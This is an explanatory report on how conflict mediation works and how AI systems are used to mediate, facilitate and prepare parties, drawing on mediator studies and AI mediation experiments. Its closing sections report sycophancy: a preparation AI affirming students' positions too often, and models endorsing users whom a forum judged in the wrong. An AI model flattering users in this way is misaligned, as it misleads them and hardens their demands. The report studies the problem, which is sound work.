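# Lessons from conflict mediation for AI systems that facilitate group disagreement

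## What mediation is, and how AI is used in it

In mediation, a third party, the mediator, helps people in a dispute reach their own settlement but cannot impose one. Courts send small claims to mediators, and divorcing couples, employers, schools and companies use them too. Since the arrival of large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, developers have used AI for parts of the mediator's job. They have also used it for related work, such as chairing a discussion or drafting a text that a divided group can accept.

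### One dispute from start to finish

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 paid participants play a seller in a dispute with a buyer played by a language model. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one. The seller said the buyer had misread the listing and refused a refund. Each had posted a bad review of the other. The refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review, and who would apologize were all open to negotiation.

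Professional mediators start work before the two sides meet. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practicing mediators for *MedAIting with the Mediators*, who said they prepare by chasing people by phone, collecting consent forms and explaining what a mediator does. All 21 said that whether a case suits mediation depends mainly on whether the parties are willing to take part. The mediators in the jersey experiment skipped this stage, but unlike real mediators, they could see how each party had divided 100 points among the four issues.

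Next, the parties give their opening accounts. Usually the party who complained speaks first and the other answers. If they can't tolerate being in the same room, the mediator walks between two rooms. DC Courts' *Small Claims Mediation*, a guide for litigants in Washington, says sessions can generally last up to three hours.

The mediator then tries to learn why each party wants what it demands. Trainers teach this with a parable about two people who want the same orange. One needs the pulp and the other the rind, so cutting the orange in half leaves both worse off than if someone had asked why they wanted it. The usual tools are eliciting, which means asking the parties for their own ideas and solutions, and reflecting, which means restating a party's feelings and interests so the party can confirm or correct them. In the jersey dispute, the parties' interests differ in a useful way. The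 buyer put 57 points on getting a refund and only 14 on keeping the bad review up. The sellers, on average, put 39 points on avoiding a refund and 30 on getting the review taken down.

The parties therefore had something to trade, and in one transcript they nearly agreed on it. The mediator, a novice recruited online, asked whether the seller would consider a refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The seller agreed to a full refund but wanted the buyer's review removed and an apology. The buyer agreed to return the jersey but wanted the seller's review removed too, and would not apologize unless the seller admitted a mistake. The seller replied that they did not negotiate with customers like this, and the buyer walked away.

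The experiment gave both sides zero points for walking away. A full refund with both reviews removed and no apologies would have given the buyer 73 points and a seller with average preferences about 30. The two had already agreed on the refund, the most expensive item, but the deal failed because they couldn't agree on the rest. If they had settled, the mediator might have written up the terms. Eleven of the 21 interviewees mentioned drafting agreements that a court can make binding.

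### Arbitration, moderation and facilitation

An arbitrator could have ended the jersey dispute by deciding it. The American Arbitration Association, which provides private dispute resolution, has built an AI system to arbitrate small construction disputes argued on documents alone. Brauer (2026), in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, describes the system as a finder of fact and law, a role that mediators do not have.

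On online forums, moderation means enforcing rules. Reddit's AutoModerator, for example, filters posts and catches spam. Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2025) argue in *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* that removing a hostile comment rarely addresses the disagreement behind it. Facilitation is the broader job of running a group's discussion, whether or not the group has to agree on anything. Researchers who study public deliberation often call a facilitator a moderator.

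### Self-determination and the three styles

Professional codes of conduct for mediators begin with party self-determination, which means that the parties decide, freely and with enough information, whether to settle and on what terms. A divorce mediator in the interview study said that pushing a couple toward agreement would be "overstepping."

Mediators differ over how much help this principle allows. A facilitative mediator runs the conversation and asks questions, but leaves the solutions to the parties. They might ask the jersey seller, "What worries you most about that review?" An evaluative mediator proposes terms, or tells a party how a court would probably see the claim. Transformative mediation, which Robert Bush and Joseph Folger developed, emphasizes settlement less. It aims for empowerment, where the parties regain a sense of control over their situation, and recognition, where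 each can acknowledge the other's point of view.

Few mediators stick to one style, and the style they use seems to depend a good deal on the type of case. In the interviews, business and small-claims mediators reported more directive action, which means pressing, criticizing or steering the parties toward a settlement. Divorce and workplace mediators stayed closer to the facilitative role. Because mediators mix styles, studying single actions is often more useful than studying styles, and a 2017 review of mediator techniques for the American Bar Association took this approach.

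Language models seem to lean toward the evaluative style. Hale and Gratch told their AI mediator to act neutrally and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of the points where it could have spoken, compared with 7% for the human novices. One of its messages proposed a complete package in which the buyer would post a short apology, and the seller would remove the review the same day and give a 20% store credit.

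Practitioners debate whether that is compatible with self-determination. Stephens (2025), in *AI and Community Mediation*, showed material on AI to six leaders of American community mediation programs, which offer free or low-cost help with disputes between neighbors, relatives, or landlords and tenants. One of them, Frances Henderson, wondered whether people who choose among AI-generated options would feel as committed to the result as people who had worked out their own. Six opinions are too few to settle the question, but a mediator in the interview study had met a related problem in practice, when an AI tool suggested a settlement figure and the negotiation stalled around it.

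### Disagreements that need no settlement

The jersey dispute has to be resolved because somebody has to get the money. The test case in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) also needs a resolution, since its three roommates need rules about chores, quiet hours and guests. But two students who disagree about abortion can share a classroom for years without settling the matter, and they don't need a facilitator to push them to agree. In many cases, people need to settle only part of a disagreement. A town needs a school budget, for example, but its residents don't have to agree on what schools are for.

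Even workplace mediation often ends without agreement. One interviewee described people who come to get things off their chest, agree to disagree and go back to work with nothing in writing. Some AI tools also start from the idea that a discussion can succeed without agreement. Sway, a text-chat program, pairs students who hold opposing views and adds an AI facilitator that probes their reasoning. *The Disagreement Lab* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Sway measures success by whether the students understood each other's reasoning, not by whether they changed their minds.

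Two other fields, deliberative polling and peacebuilding, have long experience with this sort of disagreement. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they study an issue and discuss it in moderated groups, without asking them to reach a joint conclusion. In two large online polls covering 32 countries, *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that opinions converged on some issues and diverged on others. Peacebuilding research includes experiments on dialogue between hostile groups. No single conversation can end such a conflict, and researchers look at how people regard and treat the other side afterwards.

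### How practice departs from training

American mediators typically train for about 40 hours. Garcia Ayala and colleagues studied how mediators' work compares with what the handbooks teach. They interviewed 21 mediators, 16 in the United States and 5 in the United Arab Emirates, for about an hour each. The mediators had 13.6 years of experience on average. Three difficulties came up at every stage of their work.

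The researchers call the first one invisible labor. Scheduling and paperwork take up much of it, and drafting a complicated agreement can take seven hours. Mediators also have to manage feelings, including their own. One said she tried to be "the thermostat, not the thermometer" in the room.

Mediators sometimes improvise. A workplace mediator said she sometimes breaks the rules if it feels right, even in front of her boss, and that it works out beautifully. Improvising doesn't always work, though. Caleb, who mediated between Central American and Armenian students at a school with a history of violent encounters, brought in a junior colleague, Jose, who shared a language and background with the Central American group. Jose slipped into Spanish slang with them, got caught up in the emotion and began telling them off for what they had done. The Armenian students withdrew and the mediation stalled.

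The last difficulty is that mediators have to lead people over whom they have no authority and who can leave whenever they like. Noah, a business mediator, described a lawyer who had come to posture. He could not remove the lawyer, so he focused on the client's chief executive and finance chief. Another mediator, handling a divorce in which the husband wanted his wife "on the street," kept persuading the husband until the terms were fair. That is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of self-determination, but many people would think worse of the mediator if he had kept quiet.

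All of this comes from the mediators' own accounts, which the researchers did not check against recordings of sessions. The accounts are good evidence that experienced mediators depart from their training, but much weaker evidence that the departures help. Still, handbooks and codes of conduct cover only part of the job, which should concern anyone building an AI mediator from them. The researchers sketched an AI assistant that would privately alert mediators who strayed from an agreed plan, but they recognized that it would flag Jose's slang as a breach of neutrality even when the slang was building trust.

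### The roles AI has taken on by 2026

People have used software to help resolve disputes since the mid-1990s. Online shopping was creating conflicts between strangers who lived too far apart to go to court over such small sums. eBay built an early system that automated part of the process. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy (2026) trace this history in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* and find that most courts are still experimenting with the newer AI tools. AI use is further along outside the courts, though it varies a lot with the role AI plays.

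Moderating discussions is a well-established use of AI. Stanford University's *Online Deliberation Platform* puts people into small video groups with an automated moderator. Participants queue to speak, each turn lasts at most 45 seconds according to Stanford HAI (the university's AI institute), and a timed agenda moves the group along. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reports that the platform has been used in over 35 countries and for more than 40,000 hours of deliberation. Much of the moderator's work is timekeeping, which needs little intelligence. Sway does more with language and is also in regular use, at over 100 educational institutions and in almost 14,000 conversations.

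The Stanford moderator also prompts quiet members, so that role is in real use as well. Researchers have built chatbots that do the same in ordinary group chats. A newer tool, De-Escalator, has the narrower purpose of helping someone enter a hostile chat constructively and draw the silent members back in.

The clearest commercial example in mediation proper is Adri, from the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) describes the process. Each party describes the dispute in a private chat and corrects a summary, and then the parties exchange summaries. Adri makes the first settlement proposal, and the parties vote on it. Each sees the other's vote, but the reasons stay confidential. A case can include up to 15 proposals over seven days. The base price is $299, and the company recommends the service for two-party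 disputes under $25,000. The first version ran without any human involvement, but many testers said they would feel more comfortable with a person somewhere in the process, according to Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*. The company now sells mainly to mediation providers, whose staff can watch a case and step in. Its pilots have only begun to produce case data.

Adri lets people answer in their own time, whereas AI mediators that respond live, message by message, are still experimental. In the jersey experiment, 47% of disputes with an AI mediator ended in a walk-away, compared with 58% with a human novice and 54% with no mediator, but differences of that size could easily be chance. Courts are at an even earlier stage. Stanford University (2026) has announced that a team will work with the American Arbitration Association to design and evaluate an AI-enabled dispute platform for the Superior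 Court of Los Angeles County.

Adri's opening chat partly prepares parties in private, but a research system by Bergen and Kraus does this more fully. It chains together four language-model modules. The first estimates what a party cares about, the second holds the conversation, the third checks each reply before the party sees it, and the fourth writes a report for the human mediator. In their first experiment, 38 students prepared for the roommate dispute, 20 with the AI and 18 with a professional.

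AI systems that draft group statements, which are meant to express what the members can jointly accept, have moved from experiments such as the Habermas Machine to public pilots. Residents of Washington, D.C., have discussed AI in education on DeliberationIO, a platform that Stanford researchers launched with the city government. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* describes an AI moderator that writes a consensus statement and the questions for the next round. In a related experiment reported in *Beyond Moderation*, participants voted on such drafts between rounds of discussion.

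The remaining role is arguing the other side. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes ArgumentBot, a research system that looks for arguments missing from an online discussion and adds them. In Civil Disco, which the public can already use, a user privately debates a contested issue with an AI opponent, gets coaching, and then talks to a real person who disagrees. It is not yet known whether the practice changes how people behave in that last conversation. The Council on Technology and Social Cohesion took up this question in a public trial session in October 2026.

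## What mediators say in the room, and what it does to a dispute

Training courses teach mediators standard techniques, but mediators disagree about which ones help. *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017), from the American Bar Association, reviews 47 studies that each link something a mediator did to a result. The studies span four decades and cover disputes ranging from small claims and divorces to labor and international conflicts.

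The task force sorted the mediators' actions into seven kinds: pressing, offering suggestions or opinions, eliciting, addressing emotions, working on the process (including building trust and structuring the agenda), holding caucuses before mediation, and holding caucuses during it. A caucus is a private meeting between the mediator and one party. The outcomes were of three kinds: whether the dispute settled and what happened afterwards, how the parties felt about the mediation and each other, and how their lawyers felt about the mediation.

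None of the seven actions had a consistent effect on any of the three outcomes. For most combinations of action and outcome, at least as many studies found no effect as found one. This is good reason to doubt claims that research has established the best way to mediate. Still, some actions have a much better record than others.

### Asking and listening

A mediator eliciting ideas in the jersey dispute might ask, "What would you like to see happen with the two reviews?" The parties know things the mediator doesn't, such as whether the seller has the right jersey in stock. They may also be more willing to keep to a plan they thought of themselves. Few researchers have studied eliciting. Most of them found more settlements where mediators did more of it, and none found fewer. In one study of community mediation, parties whose mediators challenged them to come up with ideas settled more often,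 and both sides achieved more of their goals.

When a mediator reflects back what a party has said, that party learns whether the mediator has understood, and the other party can hear the complaint without the insults. The Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), a study of Maryland courts, gives the example "it sounds like you felt shocked when you received that cut off notice." Mediators can also ask about feelings that nobody has voiced yet, with questions such as "How did that feel when that happened?" Asking is supposed to bring out what the quarrel is really about.

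The task force counted reflecting and attending to emotion together, and the results for settlement are mixed. In one divorce study, cases seemed to settle more often when mediators asked about feelings or the relationship. In another, they settled less often when mediators spent more time on feelings. The results for the parties' own views are more encouraging, since eight studies found an improvement on at least one measure and none found harm. In Wissler's own study of divorces in Ohio, for example, parties whose mediators encouraged them to say how they felt thought the process was fairer and said they understood the other side better, even if they didn't settle.

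The evidence for calming people down is weaker than the evidence for hearing them out. One study of labor disputes found fewer settlements when mediators tried to reduce emotional tension. Another found more settlements when mediators controlled displays of hostility, but only among union negotiators.

### Trust and the agenda

To build trust, a mediator might say, "I'd like to hear how this looked from your side before we talk about money." A party who trusts the mediator will presumably be more open about what they could give up. Seven studies found more settlements when mediators tried to build rapport, expressed empathy or offered praise, five found no effect, and two found fewer settlements. Some studies fall into more than one of these groups. In community mediation, empathy was associated with more settlements and greater satisfaction. Studies of general civil cases and labor disputes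 found that it had no effect on settlement.

Structuring the agenda means deciding what to discuss and in what order. A mediator might ask, "Could we deal with the refund first and come back to the reviews?" This breaks a quarrel into parts that people can handle one at a time. Its effect seems to depend a lot on how the mediator does it. In one study of labor disputes, settlements rose when mediators suggested separating the issues to reach a partial deal, but fell when they suggested starting with the hardest issue, grouped several issues into a package, or asked the parties for their bottom lines. In community mediation, parties achieved more of their joint goals when the mediator suggested an agenda, but were less satisfied with the conduct of the session.

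### Suggesting and pressing

A mediator can suggest a solution, as in "Would you give a refund if the buyer sent the jersey back?" An outsider can sometimes see a trade that two angry people have missed, and a party may accept an idea from a mediator that it would reject from its opponent. Three studies of labor disputes found more settlements when mediators suggested terms that kept either side from looking defeated.

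In general civil cases, disputes were more likely to settle when the mediator recommended a particular settlement, but the parties felt more pressure and thought the process was less fair. When mediators only suggested possible options, the parties still felt more pressure but did not think the process was less fair.

Studies conflict on when mediators should make suggestions. One study of labor mediation found that suggestions were associated with more settlements when hostility was low and fewer when it was high. A study of mediators who handled many kinds of dispute found the reverse.

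Mediators who press go further, saying things like "You won't get a better offer than this, so you need to move." In theory, pressure can move people off positions they know they can't hold, and it gives a negotiator someone to blame for a concession. Pressing has had some success in labor disputes, where one study found that more aggressive mediators resolved a greater share of the issues. In community mediation, parties under more pressure settled less often and were less satisfied. Only one study found that pressing improved the parties' views of mediation. It used a simulated quarrel between roommates, with mediators who had about four hours of training.

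The table counts the studies that Wissler lists for three of these moves. A study with mixed results appears in more than one column.

| Mediator's move | Settlement: worse | Settlement: no effect | Settlement: better | Parties' views: worse | Parties' views: no effect | Parties' views: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Suggesting options | 1 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
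| Pressing | 5 | 14 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Eliciting has the most consistently favorable results, but also the fewest studies. The categories are also less distinct than they look. One of the four studies that favor eliciting, the community mediation study, found that settlements also rose when mediators suggested new ideas of their own, and the task force classified that result as eliciting.

### Why most of these studies cannot show causation

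Most of the researchers studied real mediations, in which mediators choose their next move based on how the parties behave. This makes cause and effect very hard to separate. The community mediation study found fewer settlements where mediators pressed harder, but its researchers thought that stubborn parties had provoked the pressure and would have been unlikely to settle anyway.

The same problem could make eliciting look more effective than it is. A mediator who asks two cooperative people for ideas will get some, and will probably ask for more. Parties also choose mediators whose style they like, and program managers match mediators to cases. Each remark is also one of many, so a suggestion may seem to work because the mediator spent the previous half hour listening.

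A controlled experiment that randomly assigned disputes to mediators who do or don't make a given move would deal with most of this. But a mediator can't mediate properly while following a script regardless of what the parties say. Simulated disputes are easier to control, but they lack the money, history and anger of real ones.

The counts also have problems. Some studies were too small to detect an effect, so "no effect" often means that the researchers couldn't tell. Others reported differences without testing whether chance could explain them. The task force gave every study equal weight, regardless of the quality of its methods. It argued, fairly, that a finding deserves more confidence when it turns up in several settings. But repetition does less to rule out stubbornness as a rival explanation, because every setting has stubborn people.

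### Two studies of Maryland courts

To study the causes more directly, Maryland's Administrative Office of the Courts sent observers to 116 cases in Baltimore City and three counties. The parties had come to court for a trial, often over a small claim or a tenancy, and had agreed to try to settle the same day. Some had a settlement conference with a lawyer instead of mediation, and the researchers analyzed the two together.

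The observers used a detailed code book to classify what the mediator said. The 269 participants filled in surveys before and after the session. Researchers phoned them an average of 4.3 months later and reached 114. After 12 months, the researchers checked court records to see which cases had come back for enforcement, meaning one side had asked the court to make the other comply.

Mediators' remarks tended to cluster into three groups. In the first, eliciting, mediators asked the parties for solutions, summarized those solutions and asked what the parties thought of them. In the second, they reflected the parties' emotions and interests, and in the third, they offered their own opinions and solutions. The researchers tested how each group related to the outcomes, controlling for factors such as the parties' attitudes beforehand, their behavior in the session and whether anyone had called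 the police.

Of the 116 cases, 57 ended in agreement on the day of the mediation. Eliciting was the only group of mediator remarks that predicted agreement. Each extra point on the eliciting score multiplied the odds of a fuller agreement by about 3.4, though the published figures are compatible with anything from 1.3 to 8.6. When mediators elicited more, people were also more likely to say they had understood each other and less likely to say the mediator had pressured them.

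Reflecting made no measurable difference to agreement, but mediators did so little of it that a modest effect would have been easy to miss. Remarks about emotions and interests made up about 4% of what they said. Reflecting was associated with reports that the other person had apologized or taken responsibility, and with people feeling more confident afterward that they could talk and make a difference. Offering opinions and solutions had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured that day.

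Months later, however, people whose mediators had offered more opinions and solutions were less satisfied with the outcome and less likely to say that it was working or that they had changed how they dealt with conflict. People whose mediators had elicited more were more likely to report such a change. Their cases were also less likely to return for enforcement, with the odds about 65% lower for each extra point of eliciting. The effects of reflecting had disappeared.

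These results deserve some suspicion, especially the link between eliciting and agreement. Summarizing solutions carries the most weight in the eliciting score, and according to the code book, it includes summarizing what the parties have agreed and handing them a written agreement. A mediator can do that only if the parties have agreed on something, so part of the link comes from how eliciting was measured. The enforcement result is safer because the analysis controlled for whether the parties had agreed.

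The number of tests is another worry. The researchers tested three groups of remarks against 18 outcomes, so they could expect about three significant results by chance. They found ten, and six were for eliciting, which is hard to attribute to chance. Only two were for offering opinions and solutions, and both came from the minority of participants who answered the phone.

It's also unclear which part of that third group caused the harm. In the follow-up analysis, opinions counted for more than solutions, and the code book defines opinions so broadly that telling the parties you "ran into a lot of traffic getting here" counts as one. A high score also meant the mediator had asked the parties for fewer ideas. The people who were unhappy months later may have been reacting to a mediator who talked too much or seldom asked for their ideas, rather than to the proposals.

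In a companion study of child custody cases in Maryland, which Wissler describes, eliciting again went with more settlements and more consent orders, which are agreements that a judge signs. When mediators offered their own perspectives, the researchers found no effect on anything the parents reported, either that day or six months later. Parents tended to file more hostile motions in court afterwards if their mediators did more directing, a group of actions that included siding with one parent, criticizing, and asking questions that steered the parents toward a solution.

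In the custody cases, settlement was less likely when mediators did more reflecting, but the agreements that parents did reach fitted their circumstances better. Six months later, parents whose mediators had reflected more were more likely to say that they could talk to each other and work as a team. Judging mediators only on settlements would therefore have given them a reason to stop reflecting.

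So the evidence for eliciting comes from two studies of real courts, and the evidence that a mediator's own solutions do lasting harm comes from one. Neither study measured how skilled the mediators were, and observers in the District Court study recorded clumsy and perceptive reflections the same way.

### The AI mediator in the jersey dispute

Early research on AI mediators used disputes that had already happened or that researchers had prepared. Hale and Gratch report that Tan and colleagues, in *Robots in the Middle*, found language models better than people at choosing how to intervene and at writing compelling messages. Hale and colleagues had also asked a model what it would have said at each point in recorded disputes. Outside raters preferred its messages to those of novice humans, though messages that raters prefer may not work on an angry person in a live dispute.

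The jersey experiment tested that in live disputes. Of the 164 sellers, 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had a human novice and 59 had none. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, as the buyer because real buyers often don't get angry enough to need a mediator. After each message from the buyer or seller, a small model, GPT-5 mini, rated from one to ten whether the AI mediator should step in. If the rating was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote the mediator's message.

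Human and AI mediators had nearly the same instructions, which were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible and to step in for reasons such as hostile language, deadlock or misunderstanding. Sellers could earn a bonus by getting what they had said they cared about. Human mediators earned one only if the parties reached a deal, and the bonus was larger if the deal made good use of the available trades. The AI spoke 7.1 times per dispute and the humans 6.2 times.

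**Negative emotion.** The researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, score the emotions in each message, then compared the seller's messages just before and just after the mediator spoke. With the AI mediator, the average combined score for anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from zero to one. There was no significant drop with human mediators, or in the disputes without a mediator, where GPT-5 mini marked the points at which it would have stepped in. The disputes without a mediator are a useful comparison because people often cool off after a heated moment whether or not anyone intervenes.

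The study's weak point is how it scored emotions. The researchers asked 255 people to label the emotions in 50 of the sellers' messages. The model's anger scores matched these labels moderately well (a correlation of .58), but its scores for sadness (.10) and fear (.03) barely matched at all. Two of the three components of "negative emotion" were therefore mostly noise, and when the researchers analyzed anger alone, the difference between the conditions was only marginal (p = .07). Positive emotion rose after the AI mediator's messages, but the conditions did not differ significantly.

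It's also debatable how much a mediator should want anger to fall. Hale and Gratch cite a survey by Douglas and Coburn in which most professional mediators said they encourage people to express emotion freely. A seller who stops sounding angry may have calmed down or given up on being heard.

**Impasse.** The differences in the rate of walk-aways were well within the range of chance (p = .53).

**Joint gains.** A joint gain is an improvement in the total value of a deal to both parties, which they usually achieve by trading things they value differently. How much room there is for such trades depends on how far their priorities differ. Hale and Gratch measure this as integrative potential, or IP:

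IP = 1 − (B · S) / (|B| × |S|)

B and S are the lists of points that the buyer and the seller give to the four issues. B · S is the sum of the buyer's points times the seller's points on each issue. |B| is the square root of the sum of the buyer's squared points, and |S| is the same for the seller. IP is zero if both parties divide their points in the same way, and it approaches one as the overlap in what they care about disappears.

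The buyer always gave 57 points to the refund, 14 to the buyer's own review, 16 to the seller's review and 13 to an apology. A seller who cares mainly about reputation might give the same issues 10, 70, 10 and 10. B · S is then 570 + 980 + 160 + 130 = 1,840, while |B| is about 62.2 and |S| about 72.1. Dividing 1,840 by the product of |B| and |S| gives 0.41, so IP is 0.59. A full refund with both reviews removed would be worth 73 points to the buyer and 70 to this seller, or 143 in total. With a seller who has average preferences, IP is only about 0.08, and the same deal would be worth about 103 points in total.

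Hale and Gratch tested whether AI mediators outperformed human ones by more when the potential was high. The AI mediators did so for the sellers' points (p = .04), but the result was not significant for the buyer's points (p = .16) and was marginal for joint points (p = .056), which are the actual measure of joint gains. This marginal result is weak support for the researchers' conclusion that AI mediators can help parties find joint gains. Walk-aways counted as zero, so a higher average could also mean more deals rather than better ones.

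Hale and Gratch acknowledge that the results might differ with trained mediators, face-to-face talks or a human buyer. A mediator built on one OpenAI model may be unusually good at persuading a buyer built on another.

### Should an AI mediator propose or ask?

The AI mediators proposed trade-offs more often than the novices did, and their proposals were more specific. In one message, an AI mediator asked whether the parties "would both consider" one of two complete packages covering the refund, the return shipping and the reviews. A human mediator said only that "both the buyer and seller will have to make some compromises," which the researchers also classed as a trade-off suggestion.

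AI mediators may do well for reasons other than proposing more. The court evidence points away from proposals as the explanation, since eliciting did best there and the mediator's own solutions had no effect on the day. The AI mediators also asked for clarification more, listened more actively and made more suggestions about procedure, and their average message served about three purposes, compared with about one for a human message. Any of these differences could explain the results, and Hale and Gratch say further studies would have to confirm whether the trade-offs did.

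The two sets of findings may not conflict, possibly because the studies measured outcomes at different times. Hale and Gratch stopped measuring when the dispute ended. In the Maryland District Court study, the drawbacks of offering opinions and solutions appeared only months later. A package that looks good at the end of a chat could still feel like someone else's idea after that much time.

Another is that the studies measured different things. In the Maryland code book, a mediator's "solution" is a statement promoting an idea that didn't come from the parties. Questions that suggest a solution or assume a trade-off have their own codes, and neither is in the group of remarks that did badly in the District Court. Together, these questions made up only roughly 1% of what court mediators said. The District Court study therefore provides little evidence about them, though they are the AI's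 most common move. The custody study is less reassuring, because it included steering questions in the directing group.

The AI mediators also had an unfair advantage over court mediators because they could see the parties' points, so they had less need to ask what the parties wanted. A real AI mediator would have to find this out, and eliciting is the obvious way.

One study in the 2017 review, of bitter divorces, suggests how the two approaches might fit together. Some mediators investigated the sources of the conflict and the couple's circumstances, and made proposals only at the end, to break a deadlock. Others asked few questions and pushed proposals early and insistently. Couples with the first kind of mediator settled more often, and fewer of them went back to court. Both kinds made proposals, so the first kind's advantage probably came from what they had learned beforehand. This study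 too was observational, so those mediators may simply have been better at their jobs.

AI makes it possible to test this properly, because a model told to ask questions without suggesting solutions will mostly comply, and it is hard to get a person to do the same. Researchers could randomly assign real disputes to an AI mediator that only asks questions, one that proposes solutions from the start, or one that asks first and then builds proposals from the answers. None of them should see the parties' preferences in advance. The researchers would need to contact the parties several months later to ask whether they had kept to the deal and still thought it fair. If early proposals did as well as the other approaches on both measures, the Maryland result would look like a reaction to opinionated mediators. Until someone runs that experiment, asking first is the safer default for an AI mediator,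 because it adds only a few messages and the answers should improve any later proposal.

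## Private talks before and during mediation

Mediators can ask some of their questions privately, in caucuses held before the parties first meet or during a break from the joint session.

People say things in private that they would not say to an opponent. When the jersey dispute got stuck on the reviews and the apologies, a mediator alone with the seller could have asked, "If the buyer took down their review but didn't apologize, would you take yours down too?" The seller could have said yes without committing to anything, because the buyer would not have heard. The seller could also have called the buyer a liar without starting another round of insults. In a community mediation study that Wissler reviewed, parties expressed more hostility in caucuses than in joint sessions.

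The same privacy creates risks. The seller might admit that the listing was confusing and ask the mediator to keep quiet about it. The mediator would then have to watch the buyer argue a point that the seller had already conceded. The mediator also chooses what to pass on to each side and how to word it. "I will never apologize to that person" can become "an apology is difficult for them right now," and neither side can check the rewording. A buyer who spends the whole session in another room never hears the seller's account directly from the seller.

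### What caucuses do to human disputes

Only three studies in the 2017 review looked at caucuses before mediation. One found that labor disputes settled more often when mediators first met each side separately to explore the issues and the parties' attitudes. The other two, one by Swaab and one by Swaab and Brett, compared caucuses in which mediators tried to build trust and caucuses in which they pushed a party to accept a proposal. In both studies, trust-building caucuses were associated with more settlements and less conflict afterward. In Swaab's study, pushing proposals was associated with fewer settlements in employment disputes. In Swaab and Brett's, it was associated with more settlements in family disputes and fewer in labor disputes, and had no effect overall. Both studies also found more conflict afterward, on at least one measure, when mediators had pushed proposals.

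In both studies, the mediators themselves rated the conflict before and after. A mediator who has worked hard to win a party's trust may see that party as less hostile than they are. But the settlement results show the same pattern, and whether the parties settled is harder to misjudge. The pattern also fits the study of bitter divorces, where mediators did better if they investigated before making proposals.

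Caucuses during mediation have a weaker record. Two studies of labor disputes found more settlements when mediators met the parties separately as well as together and carried messages between them, and a third found this for union negotiators but not for management. Outside labor disputes, caucusing made no difference to settlement in construction, community, small-claims, child custody or employment cases. Labor negotiators may benefit because they answer to members or executives who are watching for weakness, and a caucus lets them explore concessions unseen. But in Swaab and Brett's study, caucuses during mediation were associated with more conflict afterward in labor disputes, and with less conflict over the relationship in family disputes.

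The most worrying result comes from the Maryland District Court study. The share of time parties spent in caucus had no effect on whether they settled, but those who spent more time there were more likely to return to court within a year to have an outcome enforced. They also felt more pressure from the mediator and were less likely to think the outcome fair or workable. In the Maryland custody cases, parents who spent more time in caucus were more likely to say the mediator had respected them and not taken sides, but less likely to think they could work with the other parent. These differences had disappeared six months later.

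Mediators use caucuses more in difficult cases, which could explain some of this. The Maryland researchers controlled for the parties' attitudes and for how far the dispute had escalated, but they did not examine what happened inside the caucuses, as Shack (2016) points out in *Maryland Research Offers Insight into What Works*. Mediators may also press people harder when they meet them alone. On this evidence, the best use of a caucus is an early conversation to build trust. Long separate sessions during mediation need a specific reason, such as a party who is afraid to speak in front of the other.

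### An AI that prepares one party

Many parties never have that early conversation. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, in which 34% held no substantive talks before the first session in civil cases and 61% held none in family cases. Their AI system, published in June 2026, is meant to provide the missing talks.

A student preparing for mediation of the roommate dispute types a message, for example about wanting quiet in the evenings. The prediction module estimates 11 things about the student, including their priorities, their mood and whether they are inclined to cooperate or compete, and gives each estimate a confidence score. The dialogue module uses those estimates to draft a reply. It works through eight phases, including building rapport, exploring preferences, looking for trade-offs and considering how the roommates see things. The critic module rejects drafts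 that are longer than three sentences, repeat an earlier question or ask more than one question at a time. After the chat, the summary module writes a report for the human mediator on the student's interests, the emotional themes and what to focus on in the joint session.

The dialogue module's instructions are to ask questions and not offer solutions, but in practice it also gave advice. When a user said they didn't want to dust or vacuum, it suggested pairing that preference with a chore they were willing to do.

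In the first study, students talked for eight to ten minutes with either the AI or a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale in both groups, and confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by slightly more. When working out what the students cared about, the AI had a typical error 36% smaller than the professionals'. Neither the AI nor the professionals made students feel significantly better prepared to understand their roommates, though preparing them to do so is one of the main reasons to hold such a conversation.

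The AI also agreed with people too much. About 37% of its messages affirmed something the student had said, compared with 19% for the professionals. On average, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI (up 0.20 points) and less important after talking to a professional (down 0.36). Students who came to prepare for a compromise may have become a little more attached to their demands after talking to the AI.

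For the second study, Bergen and Kraus told the dialogue module to affirm less and push back more, with questions like "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" They also told the critic to reject replies that only validated the student. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to about 17% of messages, and the critic stepped in on 22.2% of messages, up from 2.6% in the first study. Most of the flattering messages in the first study had looked harmless individually, so checking them one at a time missed the pattern.

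The change may have reduced rapport somewhat. Trust still rose, by 0.41 points, but in a sample this small the rise could have been due to chance. The results for the second study do not include the importance ratings, so it is unknown whether less flattery made anyone more flexible. The second study also had no new group with human mediators. Nobody in either study went on to negotiate with real roommates, so the evidence shows only that people felt more ready.

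### When the AI takes its user's side

Researchers call this habit sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or side with its user more than the facts justify. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 models, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed the writer's behavior in 51% of cases on average. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which are now old, so the rate for current models could be quite different.

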